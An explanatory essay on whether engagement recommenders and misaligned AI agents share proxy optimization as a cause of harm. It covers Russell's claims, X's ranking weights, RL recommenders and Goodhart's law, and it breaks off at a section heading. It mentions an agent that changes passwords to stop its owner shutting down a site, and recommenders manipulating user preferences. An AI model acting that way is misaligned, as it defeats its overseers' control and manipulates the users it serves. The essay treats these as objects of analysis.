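# Engagement recommenders and misaligned AI agents: is proxy optimization the shared cause of harm?

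## What is the dispute about?

A recommender system is software that selects a few films, products, posts or videos from a very large stock to show a particular person. Netflix, YouTube and Twitter all use them. The selection depends on things like the person's past behaviour, facts about the person and features of the items (Stray et al., 2021, *What are you optimizing for?*). An engagement recommender chooses and orders content to increase some measured behaviour, such as clicks, replies or watch time. A social media feed is likely to be the output of one.

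Some AI researchers describe engagement recommenders as the first misaligned AI at large scale, meaning roughly that they pursue something other than what people want from them, and do so for billions of users. The idea is well known in large part because of one paragraph in a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Researchers still cite it. In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) do so just before they discuss worries about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. If feeds and agents go wrong for the same reason, we can learn something about agents from years of experience with feeds. But feeds seem to do their harm with very little agency, so someone could also conclude from the comparison that agency was never the thing to worry about.

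The comparison with AI agents depends on how social media causes harm. How much harm it has done overall is a separate, unsettled question.

### The basic concepts

A platform can observe that a viewer watched a video to the end, but not whether the video did the viewer any good. The platform therefore optimizes watching as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target, which in this case is something like value to the user on reflection. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes clicks, likes, shares and dwell time (how long someone lingers on an item) as proxies. She calls the resulting mismatch functional rather than intended. The software does what its engineers built it to do, but the signal it uses leaves out part of what matters to people.

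*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping that somebody would take it away. Eating is the proxy, and what the guest wants on reflection is the target. The host cannot fix the problem by ignoring what guests eat, because refilling the bowl might have been right if it had held salad. The paper assumes a platform whose only aim is its users' welfare, and shows that it can still make them worse off by treating what they do as what they prefer.

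Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects for high values of a measure. A host who refills a bowl of chips applies a little. A host who could engineer each chip to make guests eat as many as possible would apply a great deal, and Kleinberg and colleagues think a platform with a vast amount of content to choose from is closer to that second host. This pressure doesn't require a clever algorithm. Suppose a platform's staff show two versions of a feed to two random groups of users (an A/B test) and keep whichever gets more clicks. Hundreds of such tests select for clicks quite strongly, even if no version of the software contains anything like a plan.

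Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error to maximize a reward, often one summed over many steps. The system learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A system with γ at 0 is myopic, because only the immediate reward matters, while one with γ close to 1 is long-horizon. For example, a shopkeeper who gives away olives loses money today but gains customers who have learned to like them. A shopkeeper who tried various things and kept whatever brought in the most over a year might well end up giving away olives, while one who judged each day by its own takings would stop at once. For a recommender, the action is the item shown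 and the reward is usually a click, a like or a similar signal.

Agency is harder to define, partly because AI researchers use the word so broadly. Russell's later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, defines an agent as anything that perceives and acts, including a thermostat. By that standard every recommender is an agent and there is nothing to dispute. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) gives a more useful account, in which agency is a matter of how far a system pursues a goal, plans ahead, acts on the world directly and finds its own means. It does not require consciousness. In the paper's example, a person compiling a literature review with a search engine types the queries, picks the papers and writes up the notes, while a more agentic tool takes only the topic and does the rest.

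The word "misalignment" has several meanings. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, point out that a recommender can maximize clicks exactly as its designers wished and still count as misaligned because of its effects on truthfulness or social cohesion. Researchers who worry about very capable future systems use the word for a system that optimizes for undesirable effects in the world, perhaps while hiding that it does so. Someone who says that recommenders are already misaligned may be right about their social effects without having shown anything about the kind of system these researchers fear. Some of the appeal of comparing recommenders with misaligned agents may come from switching between the two meanings.

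Agentic misalignment here means that an AI system plans and acts by itself towards ends its developers or users do not want. For example, a software agent whose job is to keep a shop's website online might change the passwords to stop the owner from taking the site down for a week of repairs. *Agentic Misalignment* is also the title of a 2025 study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, but the general term covers much more than that study's experiments on language models.

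### Russell's paragraph and its three claims

Much of the debate started with a passage early in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers by Russell, who teaches at Berkeley and co-wrote the best-known textbook on AI. Right after warning that humanity plans to build things far more powerful than itself, Russell offers social media as a small example of the danger. He writes that content-selection algorithms typically maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items presented. He argues that such an algorithm does more than find out what people like and show them that: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He says people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, so making users more extreme brings in more revenue. The consequences he lists include a resurgence of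 fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO. He then asks the reader to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

The paragraph runs together three claims which need different evidence, and a reader can accept one of them without the others.

The incentive claim is that maximizing clicks rewards a recommender for changing users' tastes as well as for satisfying them. An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a recommender makes ten recommendations to one user. Cat videos get a click half the time, for an expected total of 5 clicks. An angry political video shown first gets a click only 40 per cent of the time, but it changes the user's tastes so that each of the next nine political videos gets a click 70 per cent of the time. The expected total is then 0.4 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.7, so changing the user's tastes produces more clicks over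 the whole series. A myopic system, which considers only the next click, would compare 0.5 with 0.4 and keep showing cat videos.

The claim depends on the time horizon, about which Russell's main text is imprecise. Taken literally, the probability that a user clicks on the items presented is a short-term measure, and a system that maximized it one screen at a time would not take next month's tastes into account. An endnote in *Human Compatible* partly repairs this by making a narrower claim than most readers will have taken from the main text. Russell concedes that a simple supervised learning algorithm, which learns to predict clicks from past records, may not have the effect he describes unless it sits inside an A/B testing framework. He expects the effect from RL and from bandit algorithms (which learn by trying options and observing the reward from each), provided that they represent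 the user's state in some form, even if only as a history of past interactions.

Later work mostly defends the narrower version. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) attributes the incentive specifically to long-horizon optimization, because systems trained that way can score higher by shifting users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) credits Russell with raising the issue and names it user tampering. The incentive claim is about which behaviour would score well under a given objective, so mathematics and simulation can do much to settle it, but finding out how malleable people's tastes are requires data about real people.

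The learning claim is that algorithms have in fact learned to do this. This is a claim about history, so no simulation can establish it. Russell states it without qualification. In an endnote, he specifies which types of algorithm would behave this way but cites no measurement of one that did. In a 2021 Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, the user zdgroff asked what evidence supported the claim. zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes but doubted that current ones did. zdgroff's reasons were that making a person more predictable is hard, and that the gain would probably be obscured by noise and outweighed by the much larger gain from showing people what they already like to click on.

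Another user, reallyeli, replied to zdgroff with a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks shows it to them, and they may become more extreme as a result. In this account the change in users is a by-product, and the algorithm would behave the same way if they never changed. Most of the evidence cited fits both explanations equally well, including any finding that feeds favour extreme material or that heavy users drift towards it. reallyeli also sketched a test that could distinguish them, in which the algorithm chooses between an item that people are likely to click on and one that they are less likely to click on but that polarizes those who do. An algorithm that gives up clicks now to polarize people is doing what Russell described.

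Russell has since softened part of this. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* says only that the effect may be contributing to polarization and extremism in many countries. But the essay still says that algorithms pursuing a long-term objective will learn to manipulate people into clicking more predictably. Russell's source for this is a magazine article he co-wrote.

The escalation claim is that a more intelligent algorithm would do worse. This follows fairly directly from Russell's definition of intelligence. He measures a machine's intelligence by how reliably its behaviour achieves its objective, so if the objective is wrong, a more intelligent machine will achieve more of the wrong thing. Russell credits the mathematician Norbert Wiener with seeing the problem in 1960. Present-day feeds provide little direct evidence about this claim because, by Russell's own account,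 their algorithms are not very intelligent. The relevant evidence would be formal results about what happens as optimization increases, or experiments in which weaker and stronger systems optimize the same flawed measure.

### One mechanism, two readings

The more general thesis underlying this dispute, the shared-mechanism claim, is that recommender harms and agentic misalignment both come from optimizing a proxy. Russell makes a version of this claim in his book, blaming the trouble with social media and the danger from future machines on the same mistake, a wrong objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, treat engagement rankings as one instance of a general problem, which they analyse mathematically. Their main result gives conditions under which optimizing any fixed proxy that leaves out part of what a person cares about eventually makes that person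 worse off without limit.

A theorem of this kind shows only that proxy optimization can cause harm, so researchers need empirical evidence that it is the actual cause in both recommenders and AI agents. For recommenders, the most informative experiment changes only the measure being optimized and checks whether the harm changes too. For AI agents, researchers would have to trace bad behaviour to a gap between what training rewarded and what the developers wanted. An agent could also misbehave because it imitates something in the human text it learned from, or because a user told it to. If most agentic misalignment had causes like these, the shared-mechanism claim would be wrong, even if proxy optimization does explain the harm from social media.

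People who accept the claim can draw opposite lessons from it. One is the preview reading, that recommenders show in weak form what misaligned agents will do. Russell holds this view and calls the social media case a foretaste. The reading gains support if recommenders, or systems much like them, already do on a small scale what people fear from agents, such as giving up reward now to make the world easier to exploit later, or if such behaviour grows with capability.

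On the counterexample reading, recommenders are evidence against the idea that agency brings a distinctive risk, because they cause harm without it. No statement of this reading is as well known as Russell's paragraph. Chan and colleagues offer some support for it by granting that automated decision-making, including recommendation, can often produce diffuse and long-term harms similar to those they expect from more agentic systems. But they do not draw the conclusion themselves, and they think increasingly agentic systems need attention in their own right. One could test the reading by comparing systems that optimize the same proxy under similar pressure but differ in how much they plan and act for themselves. The reading would look strong if the more agentic systems caused no more harm and no new kinds of harm.

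The claim that deployed recommenders learned to change their users to get more clicks later matters to both readings. If it were true, recommenders would be good previews of misaligned agents, but they would have too much agency for the counterexample reading. If they only match content to existing tastes, they are better counterexamples and weaker previews.

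## How does an engagement recommender decide what to show, and where does reinforcement learning come in?

X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of the code behind its main feed, For You, so outsiders can follow how it picks posts. The feed is also fairly typical. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called the 2023 version a standard engagement predictor of the kind most major platforms use. X has since moved to a newer type of neural network, which it released in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The basic steps have stayed much the same.

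### From a whole platform to 35 posts

The first step is candidate retrieval, because running the best model on every post would take far too much computation. X (2026) describes two main sources of candidates in the notes that accompany its code. One is a store of recent posts from accounts the user follows, and the other is a search across everyone else's posts. For this search, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists position by position, adds up the results and keeps the posts with the highest totals. Filters then drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked accounts.

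A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, then uses the user's record of likes, replies and other actions to estimate how likely the user is to take actions such as liking, replying to, reposting or reporting each candidate post, or following its author. X adapted this network from Grok-1, a language model made by its sister company xAI.

The software then combines the predictions into one number:

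score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The network learns the probabilities from data, but the weights are numbers in a configuration file. The probabilities and weights together define the proxy. Changing the weight on replies changes what the feed optimizes for, even if the network stays the same.

Re-ranking adjusts the order. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code X released in August 2026, lists several adjustments. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, a third keeps 43.75 per cent, and later ones keep less, but never below 25 per cent. Posts by people the user doesn't follow keep 75 per cent. One little-seen post from a small account may be moved up to around slot 15 or 16. A later pass spreads out similar posts, giving up some of the total score for variety. X evidently thought that showing only the highest-scoring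 posts would make a worse feed. The whole process narrows a few thousand candidates to 50, and about 35 of them reach the user.

In the last step, the app records what the user does with those posts, and the records become training data for the next version of the network. They cover only posts that earlier versions selected, so a network that learns to imitate them will partly reproduce those selections. Narayanan thinks the data matter much more than the code. He expects two different algorithms trained on the same records to behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of records.

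### A worked example

Suppose the system has two candidate posts for one user, a photo of a garden and a complaint about cyclists. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are real. The 2023 weights come from Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. The August 2026 weights come from Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian report on the newly published code.

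| Action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 | Garden photo | Cyclist complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% | 6% |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | 2% | 1% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | 1% | 4% |

The user is more than three times as likely to like the garden and twice as likely to repost it. If a reply counted for no more than a repost, the garden would win by 0.13 to 0.08. With the 2023 weights, the result is quite different:

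garden: 0.5 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.255

cyclists: 0.5 × 0.06 + 1 × 0.01 + 13.5 × 0.04 = 0.58

The complaint now scores more than twice as much, almost entirely because of a 4 per cent chance of a reply. The order of these two posts flips once the reply weight passes about 2.7. The August 2026 weight of 5 is above that, so the complaint stays ahead, by 0.24 to 0.17.

The real formulas have more terms. In 2023 a reply that the author then engaged with carried a weight of 75, according to Social Media Today. In August 2026 the largest positive weight among common actions was 20, for copying a post's link. Signs that a user dislikes something carry large negative weights: −43.2 for pressing "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post. If the chance of "not interested" is 0.1 per cent for the garden and 0.3 per cent for the complaint, the scores become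 0.127 and 0.110, and the garden ranks first again.

The weights multiply the predicted chance that this particular viewer will do something, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. As Antipov explains, X's engineers added a note saying so to the code the day after its release. Some people were therefore wrong to conclude from the report weight of −234 that one report cancels 468 likes. The average chance of a report is less than a thousandth of the chance of a like, so a small weight on reports would have no visible effect on the ranking.

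The code also reveals less than it may appear to. A researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* points out that earlier releases contained explicit references to Elon Musk's posts and to Republican and Democratic ones. Any such preference could now be in the trained network, where nobody can find it by reading the code. Platforms generally can't release the networks they run or the data behind them without exposing users' private behaviour, so an outsider can check the arithmetic above but not the probabilities for a real person.

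### How platforms changed their proxies

Engagement recommenders have optimized several proxies, and platforms have usually switched proxies because the old one was visibly failing.

YouTube originally designed its recommendations to increase views. In *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), the company's Eric Meyerson explained that this had rewarded videos that attracted clicks, whether or not people kept watching. When YouTube switched to watch time, views immediately fell by 20 per cent, according to *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) by Cristos Goodrow, the executive in charge of that system. But people also spend hours on videos they don't value much afterwards, so YouTube began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counted only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and trained a model to predict the ratings of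 viewers who hadn't answered.

Facebook moved to weighted interactions in 2018. People were commenting and resharing less and watching more video passively, and the company said it wanted to encourage "meaningful social interactions". Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2021 that a like earned a post one point, a plain reshare five and a substantial comment thirty. An angry-face reaction was worth five points at first. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the Washington Post, also in 2021, that Facebook eventually cut this to zero after its data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation and abuse.

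X changes its weights much more often. In July 2026 it began giving priority to posts from mutual followers, people who follow each other. Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, thought this change should never have been necessary. In the published code, the weight on a reply rises from 5 to 20 when an original post comes from one of the viewer's mutual followers. If the cyclist complaint had come from a mutual follower, its score would have risen from 0.110 to 0.71.

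This gives people a good reason to write posts designed to get replies. In December 2026, Mick reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that X now labels posts that push people to reply, share or click. A post with the label for replies is supposed to get no credit for predicted replies, but Mick couldn't confirm that the rule is live because one switch is missing from the public code.

Meanwhile, X has been putting more emphasis on viewing time. Narayanan was pleased in 2023 that Twitter's formula seemed to ignore whether a user would pause on a post while scrolling. He thought optimizing for such pauses would promote trashy content that people can't help staring at but would never share. The August 2026 formula gives each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004, so 125 seconds add as much to the score as a like predicted with certainty. In October, Musk described new models that better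 predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post, though IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) noted that X hadn't said how much these predictions would count.

### What reinforcement learning adds

All of these proxies can be optimized myopically. X's formula estimates what a user will do with a post now, and has no term for how the post will affect what the user does later. Designers can account for later behavior indirectly by putting weight on a present action that tends to affect it, but they have to identify the action themselves and guess how much weight to give it. The weight of 4 on following an author may work this way, since a follow changes which posts the user sees from then on.

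An RL system can estimate this from data. It optimizes the return, which is the discounted sum of rewards defined in the previous section, so it gives an item credit for what happens after the user finishes it. Suppose one video holds a viewer for 10 minutes, and then the viewer leaves for the day. A second video holds the viewer for 6 minutes and leads to 8 more minutes at the next step. A myopic ranker picks the first video. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second is worth 6 + 0.9 × 8 = 13.2 minutes, so a long-horizon system picks that one. If the discount factor is below 0.5, the long-horizon system also picks the first video.

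The discount factor weights future rewards by how many steps away they are, not by how many hours or days. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Those ten steps could be ten videos in a row or ten visits over a month. To judge whether slow changes in users' tastes affect the total reward a deployed system is trained to maximize, one needs to know what counts as a step, what earns a reward and when the sum of rewards ends. Companies rarely publish all of this.

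### Reinforcement learning in use

The best-known deployment of reinforcement learning (RL) in a recommender is at YouTube. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen et al., 2019) describes a system that selects from millions of videos. It uses REINFORCE, an RL method from 1992 that makes a choice more probable in proportion to the total reward that followed it. The method assumes that the system learns from its own choices, but YouTube's logs contain choices made by a mixture of older recommenders.

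The paper corrects for this by weighting each logged choice by π/β, where π is the probability that the new system would have made that choice and β is the probability that the old one would have. If the old system showed a video 10 per cent of the time and the new one would show it 20 per cent of the time, the event counts double. Because YouTube shows viewers a set of K videos, the paper also multiplies the learning signal for each video by K(1 − π)^(K−1). This factor shrinks towards zero once the video is almost sure to appear in the set, which gives other good videos a chance to join it.

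In a live experiment, adding the second correction increased viewing time by 0.85 per cent, which is a large number of hours on a platform of YouTube's size.

The return in this system covered 4 to 10 hours, which is long enough to capture one video leading to an evening of viewing, but much too short to capture the benefit of changing somebody's tastes over several months. Chen and colleagues said only that the reward reflected various user activities, and did not publish its formula. The RL system nominated candidates, and a separate ranking model ordered them together with candidates from other sources, so the RL system didn't fully determine what people saw.

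Facebook used RL to decide whether to send notifications. Its earlier system predicted whether a person would tap on a notification and sent it if a tap seemed likely enough. *Horizon* (Jason Gauci and colleagues, 2018) describes a replacement that compares the estimated long-term value of sending a notification with that of dropping it. The system receives a reward for activity on Facebook and a small penalty for each notification sent. RL suits this problem because a person may tap on today's notification and still grow tired of getting so many. The paper reports a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions, but gives no percentage or time horizon in days.

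Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has gone furthest in replacing the whole pipeline. Its OneRec system gives every video an identifier made of a few codes. It then generates the identifier of the next video to show, much as a language model generates the next words, instead of retrieving candidates and ranking them. Kuaishou trains the system first on past behaviour, then with RL against a reward model. According to the company's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the system increased the time people spent in its main app by 0.54 per cent, and in a lighter version by 1.24 per cent.

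The system in the 2025 report is trained with RL, but its objective is close to myopic. Its main reward is a predicted score for how well the user will respond to the current video, with no sum over later visits, which suggests that it doesn't plan further ahead than YouTube's system. Knowing that a platform "uses RL" therefore tells us little about whether changing its users could increase its recommender's reward, because that depends mostly on the time horizon of the objective.

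Kuaishou's more recent work has the same short horizon. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, object that RL training builds the company's current priorities into the generator, so that any change of priorities requires slow and costly retraining. They leave the generator alone and adjust its output as it produces each code. If P(j) is the generator's probability for code j and R(j) is the estimated value to the business of choosing it, the adjusted probability is proportional to:

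P(j) × exp(R(j)/β)

Here β is a positive number that staff can set (unrelated to the β in YouTube's correction). For example, suppose two codes have probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent and estimated values of 0.2 and 0.8. With β at 1, the probability of the less likely but more valuable code rises from 40 to about 55 per cent. With β at 0.25, it rises to about 88 per cent. A lower β means more optimization pressure, and staff can change it without retraining the generator.

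This formula solves, one code at a time, the same kind of problem as the RL commonly used to tune chatbots, in which a model maximizes a reward while staying close to its original behaviour. Yang and colleagues describe the reward as business value, estimated from signals such as clicks, long views and gifts. They say that the items a user would most probably have chosen may reflect only inertia. They report consistent improvements on Kuaishou's platform. But the system's planning extends only to the end of the identifier it is generating, and the reward concerns the user's response to that one item.

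Kuaishou has also deployed RL with a much longer horizon. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Qingpeng Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes a system trained to shorten the time between a user's visits, with a return that spans many sessions. The paper reports that the system has been fully launched and has improved both retention and the number of daily users. Of the deployments described here, this one has the training objective closest to what Russell had in mind, though it rewards the system when people come back sooner, not when they become more predictable.

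### A/B testing as an outer loop

A platform can select for long-run effects without RL by running A/B tests on different versions of its ranker and having staff choose between them based on the results. This outer loop of testing and selection can have a longer horizon than the ranker itself.

Suppose one set of weights produces 2 per cent more clicks today, while another produces no extra clicks but leaves 0.5 per cent more people still using the app after three months. The company can learn from a three-month test that the second set is better for it, even though a myopic ranker doesn't account for later use. If the company keeps the second set, the ranker is still myopic, but the company has selected it for a long-term result. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt, 2015) describes A/B tests at Netflix that typically last two to six months, with subscriber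 retention as the main measure of success.

Kuaishou's OneRec has both loops. Training rewards it for how users respond to the current video, but the company also judged it in live tests by how much people used the app over seven days.

The outer loop is slow and fairly crude. Each test compares a handful of versions, proposed by people or by an automatic search, and gives one overall result for a large group of users. It can't find a sequence of videos that would work on one particular person, as a long-horizon RL system might. But its effects accumulate: a hundred successful changes that each raise a metric by 0.3 per cent would together raise it by about 35 per cent, if the gains lasted and multiplied. If some of those changes worked by altering what users like, the loop would keep them too, whether or not anyone at the company knew why they had worked.

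X's code shows traces of this kind of tuning. According to Antipov, some of its settings for new authors differ between experimental groups. Mick recorded the weight on "not interested" moving from −43.2 in August 2026 to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October and −55.72 in December. The first two changes each made the penalty exactly 10 per cent larger, which suggests that someone was adjusting it in fixed steps. X publishes the new values but not the test results behind them, so outsiders can see what the ranker optimizes for but not what X was trying to improve when it chose the weights.

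## How can optimizing a proxy do harm without an agent?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once somebody selects for high values of it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". This can happen in several ways, some of which involve no planning.

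In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants. The mildest, regressional Goodhart, occurs when a proxy equals the target plus random error. Choosing the highest scores then also favors errors that raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. In a feed, if the quality of posts and the errors in their scores follow bell curves of the same width, a post that scores 4 points above average will typically be only 2 points better than average, and one that scores 6 points above will typically be 3 points better. The platform gets lower quality than the scores suggested, but it still does better by picking the higher score. Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact measure can escape this effect, but on its own it causes disappointment rather than harm.

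Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous. It occurs when selection moves into a range where the old relationship between proxy and target no longer holds. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Similarly, watch time might be a good sign of satisfaction among people who watch for half an hour a day but a bad one among people who watch for nine hours.

The remaining variants involve somebody's actions. In causal Goodhart, the person using the measure interferes with it, like a teacher who raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything. In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the measure for their own ends. In the standard example from colonial India, people supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Posts written to provoke replies are also an adversarial case, but their human authors do the planning, not the ranker.

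Regressional and extremal effects need only selection pressure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution as one source of it, and evolution has no plans.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. In the bell-curve example above, huge errors are so rare that a top score still indicates a good post. If they are more common, the top of the ranking fills up with posts whose scores are far too high. A platform that picks a few dozen posts out of millions shows only the top of the ranking, so a score that is accurate for an average post may be a poor guide to the posts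 people see.

### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail by ignoring something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and her utility rises when any of them increases. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute requires less of another. A machine is given a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The machine changes the world gradually, and in the long run it raises the proxy as high as possible.

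The first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the process would not have converged.

This might be harmless if the omitted attributes mattered little, but the second theorem gives conditions under which it does harm. For any chosen level of utility, however low, optimizing the proxy will eventually take the person below it if at least one omitted attribute has enough room to fall and if pushing any trade-off far enough makes things either impossible or bad. Formally, the second condition is that the set of states that are both feasible and at least as good as the chosen level is compact, which roughly means that it doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction.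 This typically holds when each attribute has diminishing returns. It is also necessary, because without it a machine can maximize some incomplete proxy without lowering utility in this way.

A much smaller example shows the same pattern. Suppose someone has one unit of attention to divide between entertaining videos, x₁, and news from friends, x₂. Both have diminishing returns, and their true value to her is √x₁ + √x₂. The platform can measure only the videos, so its proxy is √x₁.

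| Videos (x₁) | Friends (x₂) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.89 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The proxy rises all the way down the table. True value rises at first because she started with too few videos, so a platform that checked on its users early would find the proxy working well. By the third row, true value is back where it started, and after that it falls below that level. The loss of true value for each gain in the proxy is by far the largest at the end, where moving the last hundredth of her attention to videos adds only 0.005 to the proxy but takes 0.095 off the true value.

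The result is the same whatever does the selecting. An engineer who tries a small random change each week and keeps it if the proxy goes up will end in the bottom row. An algorithm that always takes the steepest step upwards will end there too, and a planner that works out the best allocation in advance will get there sooner. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say their theorem also holds "regardless of the optimization algorithm".

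But the theorem assumes that the process reaches the maximum. With only one quantity to adjust, any method that keeps improvements will reach it. In a more complicated problem, a weak method can get stuck early, while a method that plans may find extreme options that the weak one would never try. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study systems that maximize an approximate measure of how good an outcome is. Under their conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and catastrophe requires extraordinary competence. They compare an untrained humanoid robot, which would probably fall over, with a superintelligent one that rearranges the world to achieve an arbitrary goal. They also prove that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results, much as stopping at the second row of the table would. So a proxy can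 do harm without a planner, but planning may greatly affect how much harm it can do.

The harm in the attention example is also milder than in the theorem, because x₂ can't fall below zero and so true value never drops below 1. Harm can grow without limit only if an omitted attribute can keep falling. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own model of a feed has four attributes: ad revenue, interaction quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best possible feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers reward only revenue and interaction quality, and the other two can't fall below zero, the process ends with about 7.1 of each rewarded attribute and a total of 14.1, which is a real but not catastrophic loss.

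The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can keep gaining if she regularly switches the proxy to whichever attributes matter most to her at the time, provided the machine works slowly enough and doesn't waste resources. YouTube's successive changes of proxy look a bit like this, though YouTube also had to consider its own revenue.

### How people can watch more and get less

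When a platform uses its users' behavior as a proxy, it can be hard to see what the proxy leaves out. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a party guest who keeps eating potato chips, and turn it into a model of a user scrolling through a feed.

In this model, the user has two parts. System 2 thinks ahead, and its preferences count as what the user really wants. System 1 reacts to whatever is on the screen. If an item appeals to system 1, the user automatically moves on to the next one. System 2 can close the app only when an item doesn't appeal to system 1.

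The model needs four numbers. Each item is worth v on average for as long as system 2 is still interested, and W is the value of what the user could be doing instead. After each item, there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more. The probability that an item appeals to system 1 is p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. This gives two formulas:

expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

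expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session the user wants, and the second covers the time they spend scrolling after they have had enough.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The user wants about five items, each worth 1 more than the alternative. Here is what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else:

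| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

If p goes any higher, a visit leaves the user worse off than not visiting. A user who can foresee this stops coming, so engagement falls straight from ten items to none. A platform that adjusts p to get the longest possible sessions will therefore settle at the point where its users gain nothing from them. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens for any values of the other parameters, as long as the content was worth viewing to begin with and only moreishness varies.

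Now suppose the platform instead makes content that stays interesting for longer, so that q rises to 0.9 while p stays at 0. The user again views ten items, but the session is now worth 10 instead of 0. An A/B test on session length would give the same result in both cases. The user is the only part of the model that thinks ahead.

Measuring whether people come back helps somewhat, but in the model everyone to the left of the cliff keeps coming back, including people who get almost nothing from their visits. Real users differ in how easily they get hooked, so some would leave earlier than others, and a long enough retention test would detect this.

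Users can also try to retrain the feed by refusing things that tempt them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, extends the model to repeated choices, with system 2 deciding whether to start an item and system 1 deciding how long to stay. Suppose a tempting video holds someone for 10 minutes and a better one for 5. A recommender that maximizes viewing time will offer the better video only if the user turns down the tempting one more than half the time, and the user gives up some enjoyment with each refusal. Shirali proves that refusing is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and that other users end up adapting to the algorithm. A small signal that takes some effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes retraining the feed much easier. X's "not interested" button, which has a large negative weight in its scoring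 formula, seems to be roughly this kind of signal.

These models show that engagement and value can diverge, but not how often they do on a real platform. To measure this, researchers have to ask users what they think of the posts they are shown.

### Two audits of one feed

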